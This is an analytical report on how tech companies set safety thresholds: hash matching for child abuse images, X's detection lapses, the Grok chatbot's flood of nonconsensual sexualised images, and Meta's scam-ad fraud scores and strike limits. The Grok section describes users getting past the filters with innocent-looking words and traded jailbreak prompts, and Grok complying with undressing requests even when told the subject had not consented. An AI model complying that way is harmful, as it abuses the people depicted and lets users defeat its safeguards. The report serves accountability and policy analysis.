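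Reporting duties probably explain less than one might expect. American companies must report child abuse material that they know about to NCMEC, but federal law does not require them to look for it. *9th Circuit Court Rules X (Twitter) Does Not Have Full Section 230* (2025), from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, reports that an appeals court in 2025 allowed a lawsuit over Twitter's alleged failure to report such material to go ahead. The court held that the company's usual immunity for what users post did not cover those claims. The duty gives a company a reason to report what it finds, but it could also discourage the company from looking. Since so many companies look anyway, they must have other reasons. Reputation is a likely one, because hardly anyone will defend a company that chooses not to check for images of child abuse.

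Consent makes images of adults harder to judge than child abuse images, regardless of a company's incentives. Kent told the committee that a reviewer can usually recognise a child abuse image by looking at it, whereas two pictures of an adult may look identical and differ only in whether that person agreed to publication. IWF's analysts also examine images before hashing them, while StopNCII's hashes start out unverified. These differences would justify more human review of StopNCII's matches, but they don't explain why a company would refuse to receive the hashes at all.

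The law and public opinion did not make hash matching universal even for child abuse images. In 2026 Ofcom was still extending its hash-matching rules for these images to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

### Gaps between services of the same company

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can require companies to explain how they look for child abuse material. The answers make it possible to compare products within one company, where missing technology can't explain a gap in detection between them.

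Microsoft had helped to develop PhotoDNA, but the commissioner reported in December 2022 that the company was not trying to detect child abuse images that customers stored in OneDrive, its file storage service. Apple was not checking iCloud either. According to a second report, in October 2023, Google analysed language to detect abuse such as sextortion on YouTube but not in Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages.

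Most of the unscanned products hold private files and conversations, so privacy may well be the reason, and many customers would agree with it. But Microsoft could read the files on OneDrive, so leaving them unscanned was a policy decision. A company that says it "uses PhotoDNA" may use it on only some of its products.

### Lapses at X

In spring 2023, while studying child exploitation across several platforms, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that Twitter was failing to block known child sexual abuse images. They ran pictures from about 100,000 tweets through PhotoDNA and got more than 40 matches. Twitter already had hash-matching technology that should have caught these images. The researchers reported the problem in April, but it continued. They no longer had any contacts on Twitter's safety staff, so they went through an intermediary, and the problem appeared to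 be fixed by late May.

This looks more like a breakdown than a decision to stop scanning, but a company that has lost many of its safety staff will take longer to notice when a tool stops working. Consistent with this, the eSafety Commissioner reported in October 2023 that X's proactive detection rate for child exploitation material fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company. X said the figure later improved.

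In 2025, Thorn told NBC News that it had ended its contract to supply X with detection software because X had not paid its invoices. X said that it was moving to its own system. These statements can both be true. X could still match hashes without Thorn's software, and its replacement may be as good or better. To show a lapse in protection, someone would need the number of matches before and after the change, or a test like Stanford's.

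NBC's other finding doesn't settle the matter. Its reporters found that posts with hashtags associated with child abuse material had grown from fewer than a dozen an hour to a "torrent", with some apparently automated accounts posting several times a minute, as NCOSE quotes them in *X Must Confront Child Sexual Abuse Material on Platform* (2025). That is strong evidence of a growing problem on X. But a post can advertise such material without containing a known image, and neither Thorn's hash matching nor X's would catch a post like that. Blocking the hashtags or the automated accounts might have done more to stop these posts.

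X's record did not go in only one direction. Three months after the dispute with Thorn became public, it joined StopNCII.

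## Grok's image editing, released without effective limits

The hashes that X received through StopNCII could not help it detect newly generated images. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

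### How the editing tool reached X

xAI added the tool in stages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok began generating pictures in August 2024. From spring 2025, people on X could tag the chatbot's own account, @Grok, in a public thread and ask it to make or edit a picture. In July, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. The company also advertised a "spicy mode". Virginia, which is suing Musk's companies, alleges that they built this mode to produce nudity, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

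On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI put an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it on X.

People could now reach Grok's image tools through @Grok, the chatbot inside X, or Grok's separate app and website. @Grok posted pictures in public threads. The other two kept pictures private unless the user shared a link.

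X and xAI say they learned of the problem on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account apologised for a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. Three days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

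On 8 January, X restricted @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, which Virginia's lawyers say "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January, X announced that @Grok would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*) that the companies also promised to block such pictures in the Grok app, but only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal".

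### Counting the images

The earliest large count is in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) by the nonprofit AI Forensics, which collected about 20,000 images that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger.

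The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk unsuccessfully sued in 2023 over its research on X, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age.

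Conger and colleagues reached their lower figure by running 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They counted only images of women, whereas CCDH also counted images of men and children.

None of these counts measures consent. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its count would include an invented character in swimwear or an adult who had asked for a bikini picture of herself. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring consent with a smaller study of what users typed. Nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts collected were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. If that share is roughly right for the whole period, a very large number of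 people had not agreed to their pictures.

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that when AI Forensics checked again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped below 10%. Most of this drop therefore came before the block X announced on 14 January could have had much effect. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had already stopped @Grok from answering such requests on 8 January, the day it shut out non-paying users. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate, and the craze may also have been fading. The total number of images also fell, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen by more than the percentages suggest.

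X itself reported a less impressive result in March 2026, when it told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say how many violations there had been before.

X was slow to remove the existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After X removed a post, people could still open the image at its direct URL.

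### What Grok still produced after the block

@Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after mid-January, though Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's website and app were much more permissive, and AI Forensics reported that they could produce full nudity and sexual acts. A Verge reporter had Grok undress photographs of himself for free in the app, in X's chatbot and on the website, which did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

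The most systematic retest is in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, inventing stories in which the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

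A second round, on 27 and 28 January, produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% in the first round to 67%, but a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. xAI's only reply was "Legacy Media Lies," and Reuters could not tell whether the company had altered anything.

These results are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it had extended @Grok's new limits to the chatbot inside X and to the app and website. Some prompts in the first round may have come before the change took effect, but the late January prompts came after it, so either the new limits worked badly or they did not cover requests like these.

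In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* reported on hundreds of public links to Grok's website, dozens of which led to sexualised images and videos, some of them nonconsensual. The pages carry no dates, so some of this material may predate the January limits. WIRED found that people had shared some of the links on X within the previous few days.

By then xAI had closed the website's main image tool to non-paying users and added software to recognise requests to remove or alter clothing. The flood of such images in public posts on X had ended, but it is much less clear how often the app and website still produce them, because xAI gave the commissioner no figures for either.

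### Whether a working safeguard existed

Grok did have filters before the flood of images. xAI told the commissioner that it already screened requests and finished pictures, for example by checking for key words such as "child", and used lists of hashes of known child abuse images. It blamed "adversarial users" who got round the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". If that explained most of the images, this would be a case of users evading safety tools rather than a company leaving them unused.

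But many users did not have to disguise their requests. One Reuters reporter asked Grok to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini and said the sister had not given permission. Grok made the picture. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined to produce any images when Reuters sent them the same or nearly the same prompts. Reuters did not ask for full nudity, so the rivals were refusing fairly mild requests.

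Disguised wording also matters less when software checks the finished picture. Conger and colleagues could sort half a million of Grok's images after the fact, apparently with an open-source object detector and OpenAI's moderation tool, since their article links to both. Such detectors make mistakes, but a user who is wrongly refused loses only a picture, so it would have been reasonable to block doubtful cases, at least for pictures that @Grok was about to publish.

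Cost doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle either. The commissioner found that the companies could have built a safer tool from the start "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits". This was a legal judgement, not an engineering estimate, but it is supported by how quickly xAI changed what @Grok would answer, eleven days after the company says it learned of the problem.

Rival tools can fail too. In OpenAI's tests of one ChatGPT image model, about one in 200 prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images still succeeded. The "industry-standard safeguards" that Virginia accuses xAI of removing may also be weakening at other companies. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people but that "now those guardrails are coming down". Still, even under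 deliberate attack, OpenAI's model failed far less often than Grok, which produced the picture in 45 of 55 attempts.

The harder objection is that a chatbot can't verify consent, because the woman in a photograph could be the user, a friend who agreed, or a stranger. The commissioner accepted that checking might be "difficult or even impractical" on a service like X. A company can avoid the problem by refusing to sexualise any photograph of a real person, much as Pinterest avoids it by banning all explicit pictures. The drawback is that a swimwear shop or someone editing a picture of herself will sometimes be refused.

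xAI had made the task harder for itself. Musk said that with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", so its filters had to tell real people from invented ones. A reliable tool for that may not have existed. On @Grok, though, users were often replying directly to a woman's photograph of herself, and nobody needed a subtle classifier to work out that a real person was in it.

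On this evidence, xAI left out an available safeguard when it launched public image editing. The case is strongest for plain requests to undress someone in a photograph and weaker for the "jailbreak" prompts that users trade to get round Grok's limits, because determined users also try to get round the limits of xAI's rivals. Virginia alleges that the companies were slow to close the gaps these prompts exploit, too.

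### Warnings inside the companies

The companies' risk assessments suggest that they badly underestimated the danger. xAI considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards. X assessed the model it had adopted in December 2024 and did not update the assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI saw no need to assess @Grok separately because it considered the account just another way into an existing service. It overlooked the main difference, that @Grok published every picture it made in a public thread.

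Siddiqui and colleagues cite two unnamed people who say safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Users also complained, and in June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. Another unnamed person, who worked on the image generator, said that from spring 2025 onwards they often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If these accounts are right, the companies had at least six months' notice before they added the edit button.

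Two unnamed sources also said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about image editing. Perhaps more relevantly, three senior employees with responsibilities in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, weeks before the button appeared. The Washington Post does not report why they left. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to its questions. xAI has since advertised new safety jobs.

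Another former employee, also anonymous, told The Verge that Musk viewed safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One named critic, the engineer Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he planned to give its leaders, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. But the warnings that eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) describes were about discrimination and information about weapons. They support the claim that xAI neglected safety in general more than the claim that it ignored advice about image editing.

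The commercial motive is plausible. Two of the Washington Post's sources said that Musk repeatedly championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok, in meetings. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December. Press coverage of the scandal could have produced much of that increase, so the increase doesn't show how much revenue a stricter tool would have cost. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which took over both companies in February 2026, later put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market flotation. In terms of the threshold formula, xAI may have greatly underestimated $L$, the cost to the company of leaving harm in place.

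### Who is responsible, according to the companies and the regulators

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". In their view, the user decides to create the picture and the company only supplies the tool. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it to users as part of a business. The companies' argument isn't absurd, since photo-editing software has long made similar fakes possible, but it applies poorly to @Grok, where xAI's own account published the image.

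The commissioner concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken Canada's privacy law. They had launched the tool "without proper safeguards", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He asked them to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, and he has no power to order a suspension, but they agreed to quarterly reports with figures and yearly outside audits. The commissioner accepted that they had added several layers of protection, but he left the complaint unresolved because they had not yet shown that these worked.

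British and European regulators can impose fines, but neither has reached a decision about Grok. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026 and decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok that X fixed. Ofcom has not yet made findings on the remaining duties. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

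The European Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before building it into the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual reports X has published under the law mentions Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The case was still open in early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on nudification apps took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

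In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public in January, when X announced limits that the app and website did not have. It also quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The company has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images.

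## Confidence thresholds and strike limits at Meta

xAI strengthened Grok's filters only after the flood of images had begun. Meta already had software that scored its advertisers for fraud while scam adverts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, but it banned only those with the very highest scores.

Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in stories in November and December 2025, which The Pulitzer Prizes have reproduced in full. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote the documents over about four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that they "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", but he did not deny that they are genuine in any of the replies Reuters quotes.

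### Below 95%, a higher price

Advertisers on Meta compete for space in an automatic auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the estimate is 95% or more. If the estimate is lower but Meta still considers fraud likely, the advertiser can keep buying adverts but must pay more to win. Meta introduced this surcharge in 2024 and calls it a "penalty bid".

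PPC Land's *Consumer group sues Meta over scam ads that fund billions in revenue* reports that the auction takes account of the bid, the chance that a particular user will respond, and the quality of the advert. A suspected fraudster therefore has to outbid honest rivals by a wider margin. The Consumer Federation of America, which brought the suit, alleges that Meta keeps the adverts and raises the price even at 95% confidence, whereas Reuters reports that bans start at that level.

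The effect on Meta's income depends on how many adverts the surcharge deters. If the price of suspect adverts rises by a share $s$ and the number sold falls by a share $d$, Meta's income from them changes by a factor of

$$(1+s)(1-d)$$

A hypothetical 25% surcharge would make Meta money if sales fell by less than a fifth and lose it money if they fell by more. Reuters describes the financial effect as mixed, because Meta would sell fewer scam adverts but earn more from each. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

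If Stone is right, Meta made no more money from the surcharge than it would have by charging suspects the normal price. But it still kept much of the revenue it would have lost by banning them. The surcharge may also favour the worst offenders, since a fraudster who takes more from each victim can afford more expensive adverts.

A 95% threshold is defensible for a ban, because a mistaken ban can cut a small shop off from its customers, but that risk doesn't justify skipping identity checks at lower scores. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. This was much better evidence than a score, but Meta responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but doesn't say when.

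A lower threshold would not have caught every scam. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams in late 2024, its staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others, which included adverts for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Meta would have had to improve its rules before any threshold could catch them.

Reuters reports that much of the fraud came from advertisers Meta's warning systems had flagged. It does not report how many advertisers scored between, say, 70% and 95%, so outsiders can't calculate how much fraud a lower threshold would have stopped.

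### Eight strikes or more than 500

Meta's strike limits depended on how much an advertiser spent. According to a 2024 document, Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" could receive more than 500 strikes and stay open. Reuters quotes no reply from Meta on these limits.

There is a reasonable case for giving large advertisers more strikes. If a filter wrongly flags one advert in 200, an honest company that runs 100,000 adverts will collect about 500 false strikes, while one that runs 100 will probably collect none or one. Meta could account for this by limiting the share of an advertiser's adverts that break the rules, instead of the number. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Meta, told Lazarus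 (2025) that he recommends a similar approach for advertising agencies, with each agency's violation rate measured and the worst agencies dropped.

The largest fraudsters were valuable customers. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together brought in $67 million a month. The threshold formula predicts that Meta would tolerate more from advertisers who bring in this much revenue.

Some employees tried to embarrass the company into acting. In 2025 one of them began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. More than six months after one report, Reuters checked five accounts it had named and found two still running. Meta removed those two after Reuters asked about them. Five accounts is a small sample, but employees had already flagged all five internally.

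### The money

| Amount | What it measures | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| About $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Projected income from adverts for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true figure is lower |
| About $7 billion a year | Income from "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear signs of fraud | No specific reply |
| Up to $1 billion | Penalties that Meta expected over scam adverts | No specific reply |
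| About $135 million in half a year, or 0.15% of revenue | The most that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

The first two amounts almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count some adverts twice. Stone said the 10.1% included many legitimate adverts, but would not give a corrected figure. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta also said fraud made up less than 10% of its revenue, but again gave no exact figure. Even if half the adverts in the estimate were legitimate, the rest would be worth about $8 billion.

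The $7 billion fits well with another internal estimate, that users saw 15 billion higher-risk scam adverts a day. Together they imply a price of about $1.28 per thousand views, within the range Twitter's adverts fetched in recent years. The 15 billion must therefore count views, not separate adverts. That figure can't be compared with the 134 million scam adverts Meta said it had removed in 2025 by early November, because one advert can appear thousands of times.

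According to a November 2024 Meta document, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with "higher legal risk", almost certainly more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The document also records that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone said that this was not the company's policy.

Other documents suggest that Meta took the risk more seriously. In 2025 it gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of legal, financial and other risks. One analysis estimated that possible European and British rules making Meta liable for users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Penalties are also hard to predict. In October 2026 Meta booked a reserve for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). That case was about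 data privacy and other statements to the public, not scam adverts.

None of these figures measures what a crackdown would have cost. When Meta removes an advert, the next-highest bidder takes the space, so Meta loses only the difference in price. If replacement adverts paid 90% as much, removing all $7 billion of higher-risk adverts would cost Meta about $700 million a year, plus the costs of enforcement and mistakes.

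The same point makes the revenue guardrail hard to interpret. If Meta counted all the income from each advert it removed, $135 million would cover only about 4% of what higher-risk scam adverts earned in half a year. If it counted only the income that replacement adverts did not recover, the team could have removed adverts earning ten times as much, assuming the invented 90% replacement rate. Reuters does not report which method Meta used.

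Meta's targets partly support Stone's claim that the limit was not a hard one. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. This drop of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the guardrail, so Meta must have expected other adverts to replace most of the income, other teams to contribute, or the limit to be exceeded. Still, the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because "We have specific revenue guardrails", and honest adverts blocked by mistake counted towards the same limit. A team with those instructions would probably hold back even if it could sometimes exceed the limit.

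Meta's later targets were modest, at 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, and would leave more than half the original share in place.

Older documents suggest that Meta prioritised scams that could cost it money. In 2022 it classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities or major brands, because those scams might upset advertisers and public figures. Meta says it has since greatly increased the number of people working on scam adverts.

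### Six months of stricter enforcement in China

Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers comes close to an experiment, because the company enforced its rules strictly for about six months and then stopped. People in China can't use Facebook, but Chinese companies can advertise on it to people abroad. They paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese revenue came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It created a special anti-fraud team, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

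Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause. One document gives the reason as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%.

Stone told Reuters that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. That may be true, but it does not explain why Meta accepted that about a quarter of all its adverts for scams and banned products came from China. In February 2025, managers gave up on bringing Chinese adverts into line with those from other countries and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said they did so to focus resources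 on the most serious harms worldwide.

The share could also have risen because honest advertisers spent less. Shein and Temu, two retailers that Meta's staff did not consider part of the fraud problem, were spending $17 million a day in mid-2024, about a third of the Chinese total. But even if both had stopped advertising, the share would have risen from 9% to only about 14%.

New agencies don't seem to explain much of the rise either. In late 2024 those Meta had just let in were bringing in $240 million a year, half of it ($120 million) from adverts that broke the rules. A rise of seven percentage points was worth much more, about $1.3 billion at 2024 revenue. Meta says it restored the freeze in late 2024.

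The share fell while the special team was working and rose after it stopped, which is stronger evidence that the team made a difference than a fall alone would be. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can rule out that fraudsters would have found ways around the team if it had stayed. At the least, Meta had measures that worked and chose to stop using some of them.

Meta also protected adverts placed through its largest Chinese agencies. When its software flagged an advert from an ordinary customer, Meta often took it down at once, but an advert from one of the 11 main Chinese agencies stayed up until a person had reviewed it. Meta called this "mistake prevention", and human review is a sensible way to avoid false positives. But the review could take days or never happen, and according to one document, the delay was long enough for scammers to reach huge audiences.

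Horwitz tested the system by buying adverts that promised a 10% weekly return. He told three small agencies that he wanted to run banned adverts, and each set up an account for $30 or less plus commission. The adverts appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of inquiries, which he answered by explaining the test. In an earlier trial without an agency, he had confirmed that Meta often shuts down flagged adverts immediately. This was one reporter with a few adverts, but it suggests that whether an advert stays up could depend more on whether it came through an agency than on what the software found.

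The clearest evidence of motive comes from May 2025, when Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month, over three-quarters of it through accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and first checked that colleagues responsible for growth had no objection. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

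Meta also says it blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them. According to Lazarus, Meta itself found more than 99% of the rule-breaking accounts linked to those partners. Neither figure covers violations that Meta missed, and an account can earn a lot of money before Meta closes it.

### Meta's evidence of improvement

The best statistic in Meta's defence is a 58% fall in user reports of scam adverts over the 18 months to November 2025. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement, but the number of reports also depends on how often people bother to report the scams they see.

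Platformer doubted that fewer reports were worth celebrating when Meta was failing to act on so many valid ones. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Meta aimed to reduce that to 75%. Those reports were about messages, not adverts, but someone who gets no response to one kind of report may not send the other. Prevalence, which Facebook published for hate speech, doesn't depend on users sending reports, but no platform publishes it for scams.

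Several public authorities have sued Meta over scam adverts. Rhode Island's complaint, filed in October 2026, relies on Reuters' reporting, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it does not independently confirm what the documents mean. In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (MediaPost, 2026). That is a fair answer to a demand for perfection, but it does not explain why Meta kept selling adverts to companies it believed were probably fraudulent.

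### The school districts' allegations

The evidence about Meta's thresholds for other harms is weaker. It comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that became public in November 2025. The plaintiffs are American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies over pupils' mental health. Their lawyers wrote the brief to get the case to trial and quote short passages from sealed evidence, so readers can't check the context.

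The plaintiffs allege that Meta had a "17x" strike policy for accounts involved in the "trafficking of humans for sex". Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, testified that an account could collect 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" and that Meta would suspend it at the 17th. She called this a very high limit by industry standards.

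Her description is broader than the plaintiffs', because solicitation can include adults selling sex without coercion. An account with 16 strikes was therefore not necessarily used for trafficking 16 times. The plaintiffs date the internal document behind the claim to 2020, so it does not show what Meta does now. If the allegation is accurate, the limit is still hard to defend, because some of those violations would involve people under coercion.

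The claim about self-harm has a firmer basis, because the plaintiffs take it from Meta's sworn answers. Meta gave 0.94 as the score at which its software automatically deletes photos and videos that promote suicide or self-injury. For eating disorders, Meta said its classifiers did not automatically delete anything.

A post that scores 0.90 may still go to a reviewer. Some caution is reasonable, since a classifier may confuse a post that promotes self-harm with one by somebody seeking help. But according to an internal document that the plaintiffs quote, violating posts can score well below the threshold, and this is a "root cause" of the problem.

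The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of minimising the problem. Meta published a figure of at most 0.05% for content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, while 6.7% of users in a 2021 internal survey said they had seen self-harm, or threats of it, in the previous week. If the 0.05% is a share of views, as in Meta's other prevalence figures, the two numbers are compatible. Someone who sees 140 posts a week, each with a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, has about a 6.8% chance of seeing at least one that does. Meta's figure could therefore be accurate and still give parents little idea of how many teenagers would come across such posts.

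According to the plaintiffs, Meta's classifiers for child sexual abuse material, which are separate from its hash matching, did not delete anything automatically either, however high the score. In 2021 product managers considered automatic deletion but decided against it, citing the risk of false positives, the harsh penalties for child safety offences, and a lack of staff to handle appeals.

Those reasons concern mistakes and staffing, not lost advertising revenue. Wrongly accusing someone of sharing child abuse images is serious, so Meta could justify having a person review every case, but that requires enough reviewers. In November 2020, after the pandemic had reduced the number of reviewers, Meta had only about 30% of the capacity it needed to review child exploitation images, according to an internal document that the plaintiffs quote.

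No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. In June 2026 the same judge refused to dismiss a related case by 29 states before trial because the two sides still disputed many of the facts (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also rejected requests by Meta and the states to keep much of the evidence in that case secret as confidential business information.

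## Protections tested and set aside because they reduced engagement

The school districts' brief also describes protections for teenagers that Meta's staff studied and recommended, but that the company delayed or weakened because they would have reduced use of its apps. Most of these cases involve default account settings, which don't require anyone to judge whether a particular post broke a rule, so false positives are hardly an issue.

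Engagement means how often and how long people use a product, and how much they like, comment and share. Advertisers provided substantially all of Meta's revenue in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its June 2026 order that Meta must maintain or increase engagement to keep that revenue.

### How a small fall in use becomes a reason to refuse

A ranking system chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. At Meta, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, models predict how a user will respond to each post, for example whether they will share it or watch more than 95% of it. The system gives each prediction a weight, adds them up and shows the post with the highest total:

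$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots$$

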